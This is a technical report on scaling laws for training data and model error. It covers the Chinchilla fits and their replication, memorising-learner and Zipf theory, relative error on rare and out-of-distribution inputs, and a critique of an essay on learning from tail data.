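# Scaling Laws for Data Coverage and Model Reliability on Rare and Unfamiliar Inputs

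## How error falls with more data, and what a sparse region is

A scaling law is a formula that relates a machine-learning model's average error to the amount of training data, the number of adjustable values (parameters) in the model, or the computation used in training. Researchers fit these formulas to series of small training runs to predict the error of larger, far more expensive runs. The formulas often fit very well, but they describe an average over many inputs, and some inputs are so rare that they contribute almost nothing to it. For example, a model's average accuracy on medical questions is of little use to a patient with an unusual disease. The average doesn't show whether error on rare inputs falls as fast as average error when the training data grow, and this is harder to measure.

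### Loss, test error and the formula

Training adjusts a model's parameters to lower its loss, a number that grows as the predictions get worse. The usual loss for language models is cross-entropy. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next, measured in nats. A loss of 1.69 nats means the geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to the correct tokens is about 18%.

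Training loss is this number on the examples used for training. Test loss is the same number on held-out examples, and is called test error when it counts wrong answers. A model with enough parameters can fit its training examples perfectly, so a low training loss alone is little evidence that the model will do well on new data. The aim is generalisation, which *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) defines as accurate prediction on new data from the same underlying distribution. Some of the unfamiliar inputs this report covers come from a different distribution, so this definition excludes them.

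The best-known scaling law comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) by Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, usually called the Chinchilla paper after the model it introduced:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the loss of a model with N parameters after training on D tokens. E is the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited data and an unlimited model, because no one can fully predict the next word of a text. The term A/N^a is the penalty for a finite model, and B/D^b is the penalty for finite data and a finite number of training steps. A and B set the size of the two penalties, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The loss above E is called excess loss. The exponent b, called the data exponent, matters most in what follows.

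Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula to more than 400 language models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters and 5 to 500 billion training tokens. They obtained E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. They measured training loss and could treat it as an estimate of test loss because the corpus was larger than the training budget, so nearly every batch of text was new to the model, although the full Chinchilla run passed over its Wikipedia portion 3.4 times. The estimate is sound for text mixed in the same proportions as the training corpus, but it gives no information about loss on any other mixture.

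### The published exponents

The power law predates Chinchilla. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) trained models for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on nested subsets of each training set, roughly doubling the subset size each time, and tested them on a fixed validation set. Error fell as a power of the amount of data in all four domains. The exponents ranged from about 0.07 for word-level language models to about 0.35 for image classifiers, well below the 0.5 or 1 that most earlier theory had predicted. Better architectures lowered error across the whole curve without changing the exponent. The exponent did depend on the error measure. For the same image classifiers, it was 0.31 when only the first guess counted and 0.49 when any of five guesses could be right.

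Hestness and colleagues also described the full learning curve. In the small-data region, the model does no better than guessing. In the power-law region, error falls as a power of the training set size. In the final region, only irreducible error remains. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the small-data region lasted until the training set held roughly 25 images per class. Every class had equally few images in that experiment, so the figure cannot be applied to a single rare class among common ones, where the model may reuse features learned from similar classes.

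Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, fitted the test loss of transformer language models trained on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. Their data exponent was 0.095, so each doubling of the data lowers the loss by about 6%. Two years later, Hoffmann's team got 0.28 in the Chinchilla paper. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the Chinchilla data points from the positions and colours of the dots in a published figure, refitted the formula and got a data exponent of 0.37 (standard error 0.02) and a floor of 1.82. They attributed the discrepancy to two faults in the Chinchilla paper: it had rounded 0.2849 down to 0.28, which matters when the exponent is applied to a hundred billion tokens, and its fitting program had stopped before it converged. Hoffmann's team confirmed the second fault.

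Other fits of the same formula give similar values. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) reports 0.35 for the web corpus C4, with the two exponents constrained to be equal. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) reports values from 0.24 to 0.36 on two newer collections of runs, depending on the collection and which of its runs were fitted.

Kaplan's 0.095 does not belong in this list, where summaries often put it, because Kaplan and colleagues fitted a power law to the whole loss, with no floor, while the Chinchilla exponent describes only the loss above the floor. The floor stays constant as data grows, so total loss falls proportionally more slowly than the loss above the floor. For a very large model, the Chinchilla formula with unrounded values gives a total loss of 2.81 nats at one billion tokens, of which 1.12 is above the floor. The slope of the total at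 that point is 0.2849 × 1.12/2.81, or about 0.11, and at ten billion tokens it is about 0.07. Kaplan's 0.095 lies between the two, so most of the apparent conflict could come from how the floor is treated, though the corpora and tokenisers also differed. *Scaling Laws For Deep Learning Based Image Reconstruction* (2022) also reports smaller exponents for total error than for error above the optimum.

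### What an exponent costs

Multiplying the data by a factor k multiplies the term B/D^b by k^(−b), so halving the term requires k = 2^(1/b). This is about 12 times the data if the exponent b is 0.28, and about 6.5 times if it is 0.37. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, point out that both published values are close to one third, at which halving the term would require exactly eight times the data.

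These figures cover the data penalty alone. To halve the whole excess loss, the model must also grow by a factor of 2^(1/0.34), or between seven and eight. Training computation is roughly proportional to N times D, so one halving requires about 90 times the computation under the original Chinchilla fit and a little under 50 times under the replication. Halving the excess loss changes the total loss only modestly. With a floor of 1.7 nats, it takes a model from 2.3 nats to 2.0.

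The smaller the exponent, the more data it takes to cut error by a given factor. *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019) used measured learning curves to estimate how much data would be needed to reach target accuracies, which were chosen after consulting experts in each field. Speech recognition would need 33 times more data than the existing datasets, and character-level language modelling 971 times more. If a group of rare inputs had an exponent of 0.1, halving the error on them would take 1,024 times the data.

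### Three kinds of sparse region

Coverage is how often or how densely the training data sample a given kind of input. A sparse region is a kind of input with few or no training examples. People use the term for at least three situations without distinguishing them, and more data has a different effect in each.

The **tail** of the training distribution consists of the many kinds of input that are individually rare but together account for a noticeable share of it. If a kind of input has probability p, a training set of D examples contains about pD examples of it. A question type with a probability of one in ten million appears about 100 times in a billion examples and about 1,000 times in ten billion. More data from the same source therefore adds rare examples at a known rate, but it multiplies the count of every common input by the same factor, so the rare kind remains the same fraction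 of the data.

**New combinations of familiar parts.** A set of photographs may include thousands of cows and thousands of beaches but no cow on a beach. Coverage therefore depends on whether one counts the parts or their combinations. A thousand objects in a thousand settings under a hundred kinds of light and weather make 100 million combinations, so ten million photographs would leave at least 90% of them without an example. Collecting more photographs fills some of these gaps, but the better hope is that the model learns cows and beaches separately and can handle a cow on a beach without having seen one. Counting examples doesn't show whether it can.

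**Inputs from another distribution.** Researchers call an input out-of-distribution (OOD) when it comes from a different distribution than the training data, and in-distribution otherwise. A typical case is a model trained on scans from one hospital and used on scans from another hospital with a different machine. More scans from the first hospital may add no examples of what the second machine produces, so any improvement has to come from features that the two sources share. Some distributions have a lot in common. Kaplan and colleagues trained models on one collection of web pages and also tested them on books, Wikipedia and a broader web crawl. As the models grew, loss on the other texts fell in parallel with loss on the training distribution, and the gap between them stayed small and nearly constant. This is encouraging, but the experiment varied model size, and all the test sets were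 ordinary written text, so the shift was mild.

The boundaries between these cases are blurry. Snow may be a tail event in driving data from a warm region. If the same car is driven in Norway, snow becomes much more frequent, so it is OOD in the sense that matters for average error, even though the training set contained some. Likewise, a cow on a beach may have a tiny probability under the training distribution and just not appear in the training set. It still helps to check which case a result tested, because success in one is weak evidence about the others.

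### Relative error

To compare a sparse region with the rest, one needs a measure of the gap. Relative error is the error on one group of inputs divided by the error on a baseline group or on the average. If both errors follow power laws in the data, with any floors set aside, the ratio is a power law too, a form that Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, use to compare groups of text:

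R(D) = (B_rare/B_base) × D^(b_base − b_rare)

The first factor is the rare group's initial disadvantage, and the exponent is the difference between the two groups' rates of improvement. If the rare group has the larger data exponent, the ratio falls as data grows. If the exponents are equal, the ratio stays constant. If the rare group has the smaller exponent, the ratio rises, even though both groups keep improving.

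Suppose that 99% of test inputs are common and 1% are rare. A model starts with an error of 10% on the common inputs and 40% on the rare ones, so its average error is 10.3% and its relative error, rare divided by common, is 4. If the common inputs have a data exponent of 0.3, multiplying the training data by 100 reduces their error to 2.5%. The new rare error, and therefore the new average and relative errors, depend on the exponent of the rare group.

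| Data exponent of rare group | Error on rare inputs | Relative error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (gap narrows) | 6.3% | 2.5 | 2.55% |
| 0.3 (gap stays) | 10.0% | 4.0 | 2.59% |
| 0.1 (gap widens) | 25.2% | 10.0 | 2.74% |

The error on rare inputs differs fourfold between the top and bottom rows, but the average error hardly changes. Power laws fitted to the average alone would have exponents of about 0.30, 0.30 and 0.29. That spread is smaller than the standard error of 0.02 on the exponent in the replication of Chinchilla. Adding data until the average curve bends would not help much either, because in the bottom row the rare inputs contribute as much error as the common ones only after the data have grown about nine-million-fold.

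In the bottom row, the gap shrinks from 30 percentage points to about 23 while the ratio more than doubles, so anyone who says a gap is closing needs to specify which measure they mean. The ratio of two losses also rises slowly when both fall by the same amount, as in Kaplan's test on other texts. For example, 3.3 against 3.0 nats is a ratio of 1.10, and 2.3 against 2.0 is 1.15. Part of that constant difference may be irreducible, since some kinds of text are harder for any model to predict. Dividing excess losses, meaning the loss above each group's irreducible floor, would remove the problem but would require a separate floor for every group.

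### From the average curve to a forecast

Those floors are hard to estimate, even for average loss. Videau and colleagues found that none of their runs came near the scale at which loss levels off, so they could measure the total loss but not how much of it was floor. When they let model size and the amount of data interact in the formula, the estimated floor on one collection of runs dropped from 0.45 to 0.03.

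The average curve is therefore a less certain guide than its smooth plots suggest. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) searched for parameter values that matched four published collections of runs at least as well as the standard fit. When these equally good fits were extrapolated to 300 times the largest training computation, their estimates of the computation needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) reports that the original law does not extend to models trained on far more tokens per parameter than Chinchilla's runs used. Practical advice drawn from the law has held up better. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) perturbed the analysis in several ways and still recovered the recommended balance between model size and data. However, errors that leave this balance nearly unchanged can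 still make predictions of the loss badly wrong.

Forecasting error on rare inputs from average error also requires assuming a known relation between the two. For inputs in the tail of the distribution, that relation might follow from how often each kind of input occurs. For new combinations, it depends on how the model uses the parts, and when the distribution changes, there may be no stable relation. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* describes out-of-distribution performance as often less predictable than in-distribution loss, with curves that sometimes bend or even reverse as scale grows. It is therefore unclear whether a falling average error curve can predict reliability on any rare inputs, and if so, on which ones.

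## Theory of coverage: when a rare case gets learned

The simplest theory of how rarity affects error concerns a learner that only memorizes. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, showed that such a learner has a power-law learning curve if the frequencies of its inputs follow a power law. The model is much cruder than a neural network, but its average error and its error on any single rare input come from the same formula, so one can compare them exactly.

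### A learner that only memorises

The inputs are discrete items, such as words the learner has to classify. Each draw is independent and produces item i with probability p_i, and each item always has the same correct label. In training, the learner stores each item it meets together with its label. At test time, it looks the item up and answers correctly if it has stored it. An item it hasn't stored counts as an error.

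To find the expected error after n training examples (n is the D of the earlier formulas), take one item at a time. A single draw misses item i with probability 1 − p_i, so all n draws miss it with probability (1 − p_i)^n. The next test input is item i with probability p_i. The learner errs on item i only if both things happen, and they are independent, so the probabilities multiply. Adding up all the items gives

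E(n) = Σ p_i (1 − p_i)^n

If the learner guesses among K labels for a new item, the sum is multiplied by 1 − 1/K but otherwise unchanged.

Each term in this sum falls exponentially once n is large, so no single term is a power law. If there are only m items, all equally likely, the whole error falls roughly as e^(−n/m). A power law with a small exponent needs many items whose probabilities differ by orders of magnitude, so that the terms for common items become negligible early and ever rarer items account for most of the remaining error.

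Zipf data have this property. Let p_i be proportional to i^(−z), where i is the item's rank and z is the frequency exponent, which must exceed 1 if the list of items is endless. For small p, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−np). This is near 1 while the expected count np is well below one, and near 0 once np is well above one. As an approximation, then, the learner knows every item with np_i above one and no others. Since p_i falls as i^(−z), the boundary lies at a rank proportional to n^(1/z). The items beyond rank r have a total probability proportional to r^(−(z−1)). Putting the boundary rank in place of r gives

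E(n) ∝ n^(−(z−1)/z)

The data exponent is therefore (z − 1)/z. It is 1/2 for z = 2, 1/3 for z = 1.5 and only 0.09 for z = 1.1, so a heavier tail means slower learning. The value 1/3 is close to the published exponents for language models, but Hutter does not know whether the relation holds outside the model, so it would be rash to infer from the match that z = 1.5 for text. Word frequencies have z close to 1. At z = 1 the formula gives an exponent of zero, and the probabilities of an infinite list have no finite sum. When Hutter applied the model to the first 20,469 words of a book, more than half of the distinct words occurred only once. The learning curve looked roughly like a power law at first, then fell faster because the vocabulary was finite and new words ran out.

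It is generous to assume that a learner needs to see an item only once to learn it. In *Effective Frontiers*, Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026) proved that the exponent stays the same if the learner needs m sightings instead. The boundary then lies where the expected count is about m, so reaching a given rank takes roughly m times as much data.

### One rare item against the average

For z = 2, Hutter's more careful calculation gives an average error of about 0.886/√n. After a million examples this is 0.089%, just under one error in a thousand. (If the probabilities follow an inverse-square law exactly from the first item on, the constant is 0.69 and the error 0.069%. The difference doesn't matter below.)

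An item with a probability of one in a million has an expected count of one after a million examples, but the chance that it has never appeared is still e^(−1), or about 37%. Dividing this chance by the average error gives the item's relative error.

| Training examples | Chance the item is still unseen | Average error | Relative error of the item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 99% | 0.89% | 112 |
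| 100,000 | 90% | 0.28% | 323 |
| 500,000 | 61% | 0.13% | 484 |
| 1,000,000 | 37% | 0.089% | 415 |
| 3,000,000 | 5% | 0.051% | 97 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.005% | 0.028% | 0.16 |

The last column is proportional to √n × e^(−np). The first factor comes from the falling average and the second from the item's chance of being absent. The logarithm of this product has slope 1/(2n) − p, so the product peaks at n = 1/(2p), which is 500,000 examples for this item. The gap widens until then because the average improves quickly while the item hardly benefits. After that the gap shrinks rapidly, and beyond about eight million examples the item is safer than the average input.

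A percentage such as 37% describes many training runs. Any one trained model either has learned the item or hasn't, so a user who repeatedly encounters this case gets the right answer every time or never. For other values of z, the relative error is proportional to n^((z−1)/z) × e^(−np), which always rises until n = (z−1)/(zp) and then falls. Measurements at two data sizes could therefore show a gap widening or narrowing in the same model.

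Groups of rare items behave differently from single items. Few developers can follow a single item, so they are more likely to track a class, such as all items with a probability below one in a million. With z = 2, this class accounts for about 0.1% of test inputs. Its relative error also starts near 112 at 10,000 examples, but it reaches 843 at a million examples and keeps rising towards 1,000 without ever collapsing, because the class always contains even rarer items. Eventually almost all remaining errors fall inside the class, so the average error is about 0.1% of the error within it. From then on, both errors fall as 1/√n and their ratio stays near 1,000. Every single rare item can therefore catch up with the average even though the class as a whole never does.

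### When rare errors cost more

So far every error has counted the same. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, give rarity and importance separate exponents. The item at rank r still occurs with probability proportional to r^(−z), but until the learner has seen it, it adds an amount proportional to r^(−w) to the expected loss. The boundary between seen and unseen items remains at a rank proportional to n^(1/z), because it depends only on how often items occur. The loss from items beyond rank r is now proportional to r^(−(w−1)), so the data exponent becomes (w − 1)/z. The original result is the special case w = z, where an unseen item's contribution to the loss is proportional to its frequency.

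Suppose that z = 2, but the harm from an error grows with the square root of the item's rank, as it might in medicine if doctors most needed to catch the uncommon conditions. Each item's contribution to the total harm is its frequency times the harm from an error on it, so w = 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 and the exponent drops from 0.5 to 0.25. Halving the total harm then takes sixteen times the data, compared with four times for halving the number of errors. If harm grew in direct proportion to rank, w would be 1 and the total harm from an endless tail would be infinite, so the calculation would only be meaningful for a finite list of items.

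Sous and Winer (2026), in *Asymmetric Scaling Laws from Sparse Features*, proved a matching theorem for a linear model. Each of their inputs is a long list of features, most of them zero. Feature j is active with probability j^(−(α1+1)), and a second parameter, α2, sets how strong it is when active. The data exponent is

(α1 + α2 + 1)/(α1 + 1)

for α1 above zero, which is (w − 1)/z in different symbols, with z = α1 + 1 and w = α1 + α2 + 2. The exponent for model size is just the numerator, so it is larger. A model with plentiful data can always use more parameters, but a model with plentiful parameters has nothing to learn from about features that never became active in training. For α1 = 1 the number of features ever observed grows as the square root of the data, and a hundredfold larger dataset reveals only ten times as many.

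To test whether the effect holds outside linear models, Sous and Winer trained a network with a fixed random first layer and a nonlinear activation function. With α1 = 1 and α2 = 0.3, the linear theory predicts exponents of 1.15 for data and 2.3 for model size. The fits gave about 1.2 and 1.5. The data exponent was close to the theory and still the smaller of the two, but the nonlinearity removed most of the gap between them. Because the first layer was not trained, the experiment does not show whether a fully trained network could learn a better representation of rare features.

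### Estimating the share of cases never seen

The sum E(n) is also the expected missing mass, the total probability of all items that have not yet appeared in the training sample. Ecologists estimate the same quantity when they ask how likely the next specimen is to belong to a new species, and Hutter notes that the formula is equivalent to a model that the statistician Anne Chao used for that purpose in 1981.

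Nobody knows the true frequencies of rare items, so nobody can compute the sum directly. The Good–Turing estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gets around this by counting the singletons, the items that occur exactly once in the sample, and dividing by n. It works because item i occurs exactly once with probability n p_i (1 − p_i)^(n−1). Adding this up over all items gives the expected number of singletons, and dividing by n leaves

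Σ p_i (1 − p_i)^(n−1)

which is the expected missing mass after n − 1 examples. One example fewer makes almost no difference in a large sample. In the case of z = 2, a million examples would contain about 886 singletons, so the estimate is 0.089%, in agreement with the error calculated from the true frequencies.

The numbers are much larger for a heavier tail. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, considered 50,000 examples drawn from a list of 50,000 items with z = 1, a value that is possible because the list is finite. About 17% of the examples are singletons, so about 17% of new inputs will be items missing from the training set. Guessing between two labels on those inputs gives an error of 8.5%, which is the lowest error Feldman computes for any learner on that problem.

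A Good–Turing estimate gives the total probability of unseen items, but doesn't identify them or measure how much harm an error on them would do. It applies only to new inputs from the same source as the sample. It also depends on a rule for when two inputs count as the same item. With exact matching, nearly every photograph or long sentence appears only once, so the estimate is close to 100%, which is correct but useless. Grouping photographs by species, angle and lighting gives a more sensible estimate, but assumes that these groups are the ones that matter for the model. Some lower bounds on how often language models hallucinate, or confidently make false statements, also use the count of items that appear only once.

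### Why a long tail calls for memorisation

Feldman argued that when data has a long tail, a near-optimal learner has to fit every training example perfectly, including odd and mislabelled ones, even though this looks like overfitting. Feldman models each class as a mixture of subpopulations. Pictures of birds, for instance, include many species, some photographed from unusual angles or half hidden by leaves. The learner has no advance information about how common each subpopulation is, and it cannot predict the label of a new subpopulation well from the others.

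When a subpopulation has a single example among n, that example is not enough to tell how common the subpopulation is. If its frequency is around 1/n, memorising the label removes errors on about 1/n of all future inputs. If the example is an outlier so rare that nothing like it will come up again, memorising the label gains nothing but does little harm. The best policy is therefore to memorise every singleton.

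Memorising has a precise meaning here. It is the probability that the trained model gives example i its training label, minus the same probability after training without example i. A large difference means that the model could not have worked out the label from the rest of the data. Feldman proved that a learner's expected error exceeds the lowest possible error by at least

τ × (expected number of singletons the learner gets wrong)

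where τ is the average true frequency of an item, given that it occurred once in the sample. In the example with 50,000 items, τ is about 0.47/n. A learner that only guesses between two labels on the singletons gets half of them wrong, and since they make up 17% of the sample, its excess error is about 0.47 × 0.17 × 0.5, or 4 percentage points. This comes on top of the unavoidable 8.5%.

The result depends on the shape of the tail. If every item's frequency is either far above or far below 1/n, then τ is tiny and a learner can ignore its singletons with almost no increase in error. Zipf distributions have substantial probability near 1/n at any sample size, so a learner still needs to memorise as the dataset grows, though the items it has to memorise become rarer.

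If the theory is right, methods that limit memorisation should reduce accuracy most on rare cases. One way to test this is with differentially private training, which caps the influence of any one example on the model. Feldman cites results in which it lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits, and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographs of house numbers, which are more varied. Other studies Feldman cites found that the losses were concentrated on atypical images and less well represented subpopulations. These results fit the theory, but private training also adds noise to the learning process, which could itself hurt accuracy on rare groups.

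Better evidence comes from a follow-up by Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang on standard image collections. They found pairs of similar, unusual images, one in the training set and one in the test set, where removing the training image sharply lowered accuracy on its partner but had no significant effect on the other test images. At least some memorised examples therefore help the model with similar rare cases, as the theory predicts. It is less clear how much of a typical dataset behaves this way, and a survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), expresses doubt that the theoretical settings carry over to more typical datasets.

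### Inputs that never repeat

Looking up photographs by exact match would fail on nearly every new one, so a learner has to use close examples instead. Coverage then depends on the distance between a new photograph and the examples the learner has seen.

*A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) bases a theory of scaling on the number of independent ways in which realistic inputs vary. An image may have a million pixel values, but realistic images vary in far fewer ways. This number is the intrinsic dimension d, and the set of realistic inputs is the data manifold. A d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 can be divided into s^(−d) cells of side s. If the model uses one constant value per cell, and the target function changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between inputs, the error in a cell is proportional to s and the squared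 error to s². If the model fits a sloping plane in each cell and the target has bounded curvature, the squared error is proportional to s⁴. With N parameters and one cell per parameter, s is N^(−1/d), so the loss falls as N^(−2/d) with constant values and N^(−4/d) with planes.

Sharma and Kaplan derived this for the number of parameters N. The same reasoning applies to training examples, an extension that Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, attributes to Bahri and colleagues along with Sharma and Kaplan. It also shows what happens in a sparse region. Let ρ be the density of the training distribution around a test input. The expected number of the n examples within a distance r of it is proportional to nρr^d. The nearest example lies roughly where this number reaches one, so

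distance to nearest example ∝ (nρ)^(−1/d)

*A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) uses the same relation between density and distance to define the intrinsic dimension of a dataset.

The number of examples and the density enter only as a product. Every region with some density therefore has the same data exponent, and a sparser region has a worse constant. If a region is 1,000 times sparser and d = 10, the nearest example is 1,000^(1/10), or about two, times as far away. An error proportional to distance doubles. A squared error is four times as large for the constant-value model and about sixteen times for the model with sloping planes. The penalty depends strongly on d:

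| Intrinsic dimension d | Distance in a region 1,000 times sparser | Data needed to halve any distance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 times as far | 4 times |
| 5 | 4 times as far | 32 times |
| 10 | 2 times as far | 1,024 times |
| 50 | 1.15 times as far | about 10^15 times |

In high dimensions, all inputs are far from their neighbours. A sparse region is therefore hardly worse off than a dense one, but more data also helps little, as the last column shows.

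For smooth targets, the error in a sparse region relative to that in a common region stays constant as data grow, whereas the relative error of a single memorised item rises and then falls sharply. The ratio stays constant only if the target is equally smooth in both regions and the inputs have the same dimension. If the rare inputs vary in 20 independent ways and the common ones in 10, the rare exponent is half as large and the ratio grows without limit. The sparse region must also already contain some examples. If its total probability is P, the formula applies only once nP, the expected number of examples in the region, is well above one. Before that, the nearest example usually lies outside the region, so its distance doesn't depend on the local density.

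The theory fits some real networks better than others. Sharma and Kaplan trained a small network to imitate another network with a known number of input features, and found that the exponent for model size closely matched 4/d. For GPT-type language models, the exponent of about 0.076 would imply 53 dimensions, but the measured dimension was at least 90. The theory allows this because 4/d is only a lower bound on the exponent, and a target with simple structure can be easier to learn. The table therefore can't reliably predict the penalty for a sparse region of text.

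Brill combined the two kinds of coverage in one model. Inputs belong to separate clusters, and each cluster has its own smooth target function. A learner must first draw at least one example from a cluster and then enough further examples to resolve the function inside it. The clusters come from percolation theory, the mathematics of how randomly placed links join up into connected patches. At the critical point where a giant patch is about to form, in data with many dimensions, cluster sizes follow a Zipf law with z = 2 and each cluster has an intrinsic dimension of 4. The loss is then a sum of two terms:

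- n^(−1/2), from clusters that the training set has missed
- n^(−c/4), from clusters that it has sampled too thinly, where c is 2 for a model that is constant within cells and 4 for one that uses sloping planes

The term with the smaller exponent eventually dominates. With sloping planes, finding the clusters is the slow part, so a model that generalises within each cluster still has the memorising learner's exponent of 1/2. The error on a rare cluster would stay high until n reaches about one over the cluster's probability, then fall as a power law. Brill tested the formulas on small datasets simulated from the same theory, so the experiments check the mathematics but not whether natural data have this structure.

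### Outside the range of the data

The support of a distribution is the set of inputs it can produce. For an input inside the support, the distance to the nearest example shrinks to zero as n grows, however slowly. For an input outside the support, more data from the same source can reduce that distance only to the input's distance from the edge of the support.

Whether this matters depends on what one can assume about the target function. Two target functions that agree everywhere inside the support but differ outside it generate the same training data with the same probabilities, so no learning method can tell them apart at any sample size. Where they differ, any prediction is wrong for at least one of them. If the target can change only at a limited rate, its value just outside the support must be close to its values just inside, which bounds the error of a sensible prediction there. But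 this bound grows with distance from the support and doesn't fall with n. A data exponent measured inside the support is therefore no evidence about error outside it.

Networks may still do well outside the support if they have learned a rule that also holds there, just as someone who has practised adding three-digit numbers can add four-digit ones. Any guarantee then depends on the rule and on the reasons for believing that the model has learned it, not on coverage theory.

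### What the models leave out

The memorising learner cannot apply what it learns from one item to another. Its predicted error is therefore too high for inputs that follow a shared pattern, such as the past tense of an unfamiliar regular verb, but about right for arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's date of birth. Even memorised tail examples may help with other inputs, since *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that a model can combine them with other features it has learned.

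In other respects, the model overestimates what a learner will learn. When labels are noisy, a learner needs to see an item repeatedly to average out the mistakes, and Hutter's extension to noisy labels adds a separate error term for this. The model also assumes unlimited storage. Zou and colleagues show that in a finite network, the number of parameters also limits how far down the ranking of items the network can learn. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) found in experiments that narrow networks learn the most useful features first, so a rare item can appear in the training data and still go unlearned.

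The formulas also simplify by treating examples as independent draws. Web text contains many copies and near-copies of the same page, and a hundred copies of one article about a rare disease are closer to one independent example than to a hundred. So n should be the number of independent examples, which can be much smaller than the number of tokens in the corpus.

The same exponent can still appear in networks that generalise. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025), in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, generated strings from an artificial grammar in which a class label expands, rule by rule, into the final string. They gave the rules at one level Zipf frequencies and trained deep convolutional networks, a type of network common in image recognition, to recover the label. Test error improved little until the training set was large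 enough to reveal the grammar, and eventually fell with the exponent (z − 1)/z, as it does for the memorising learner. The length of the initial plateau increased with the number of rules per symbol and, exponentially, with the number of levels. For next-symbol prediction, the task on which language models train, the hierarchy of the grammar set the exponent, and the Zipf frequencies affected only the finer details of the curve.

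## Rival theories: noisy labels, language statistics and fixed exponents

In the coverage models, a network fails to learn a rare case because the training set contains it too few times or not at all. But a network might also see a case repeatedly and still fail to learn it, and its average loss might fall at a rate that depends little on how often each case occurs. Theories published in 2026 develop both possibilities, and they make different predictions about how much more data a rarer case needs.

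### Noise from common examples

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, argue that common examples can interfere with learning from rare ones. They published the essay on the website of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems. The argument starts from ambiguity in driving data, where a driver could reasonably merge now or wait, but the recording shows only one choice.

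In their model, 90% of training examples belong to one common type, and a fair coin flip decides each one's label. The other 10% follow a Zipf distribution over many rare cases, each with one correct label. A network with one hidden layer learns by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the parameters slightly after each example to lower the loss on it.

Take a rare case with probability p, and the weight that the network must change to learn it. After T steps the case has appeared about pT times and has pushed the weight in the same direction each time, so the signal is proportional to pT. The common examples push the weight up or down at random. Random pushes partly cancel, so their sum grows only as √T. If the inputs have d dimensions, only about 1/√d of a typical push lies along the direction that matters, which leaves noise of about √(T/d). The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore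 p√(Td). It reaches one, and the network can learn the case, at about

T = 1/(d p²)

A memorising learner needs about 1/p examples to learn a case of probability p, which amounts to about one sighting. Here the network needs 1/(dp) sightings, so rarer cases take more sightings to learn. With d = 1,000, a one-in-10,000 case takes about 100,000 steps and 10 sightings, while a one-in-a-million case takes about a billion steps and 1,000 sightings. For cases more common than 1/d, the formula gives less than one sighting, and ordinary coverage sets the limit instead.

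As in Hutter's model, the average error ε is the total probability of the cases that the network has not yet learned. For Zipf data, the most common of these has a probability p proportional to ε^(z/(z−1)), and substituting this into the formula for T gives

ε ∝ T^(−(z−1)/(2z))

This is half of Hutter's exponent. For z = 2, the required steps grow as 1/ε⁴ and the exponent is 1/4 instead of 1/2. For z = 1.25, they grow as 1/ε¹⁰ and the exponent is 0.1 instead of 0.2. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe z = 2 as typical of natural language, but Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, measured a value close to 1 for tokens.

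The essay describes the slow rate as a fundamental information-theoretic limit, but the model doesn't support this. Every rare case has a fixed label, so a learner that stored its examples would need to see each case only once, and any obstacle lies in SGD.

Even for SGD, the noise has to reach the weights that handle rare cases. A hidden unit in the model outputs zero and receives no gradient whenever its input is below a threshold. In the solution that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua construct, the units for rare cases are off whenever a common example appears, so common examples can't move their weights. The noise can therefore do damage only before the network gets near that solution, and the essay doesn't calculate how long this phase lasts. The random pushes also average to zero only while the network predicts even odds for common examples. Once the prediction moves away, later examples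 tend to push it back, and a pure random walk leaves out this correction.

The essay reports no training runs, and its suggestion that deeper networks would scale even worse is a conjecture. Experiments are needed to determine whether common examples disturb rare ones in real networks, and small models allow direct tests of this gradient interference.

### Checking the figure of 10^20

To show how much data slow scaling requires, the essay attributes an exponent below 0.1 to the Chinchilla law and considers cutting error a hundredfold, from 1% to 0.01%. With an exponent of 0.1, this would take 100^(1/0.1), or 10^20, times as much data. The two published estimates of the Chinchilla exponent are about three to four times 0.1.

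| Data exponent | Data needed for a hundredfold cut |
|---|---|
| 0.1 (the essay's figure) | 10^20 times |
| 0.28 (Chinchilla) | 10^7.1, or about 14 million times |
| 0.37 (replication) | 10^5.4, or about 250,000 times |

The headline figure is too high by a factor of trillions. The essay's exponent is close to Kaplan's value for total loss. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) found that leaving the loss floor out of a fit can reduce the exponent by more than half.

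The corrected factors don't carry over directly to driving either, because they describe excess loss on text, and nobody has shown that driving mistakes fall at the same rate. The essay's own theory gives 10^20 for z = 1.25 and 10^8 for z = 2, but the essay includes no measurement of z for driving data.

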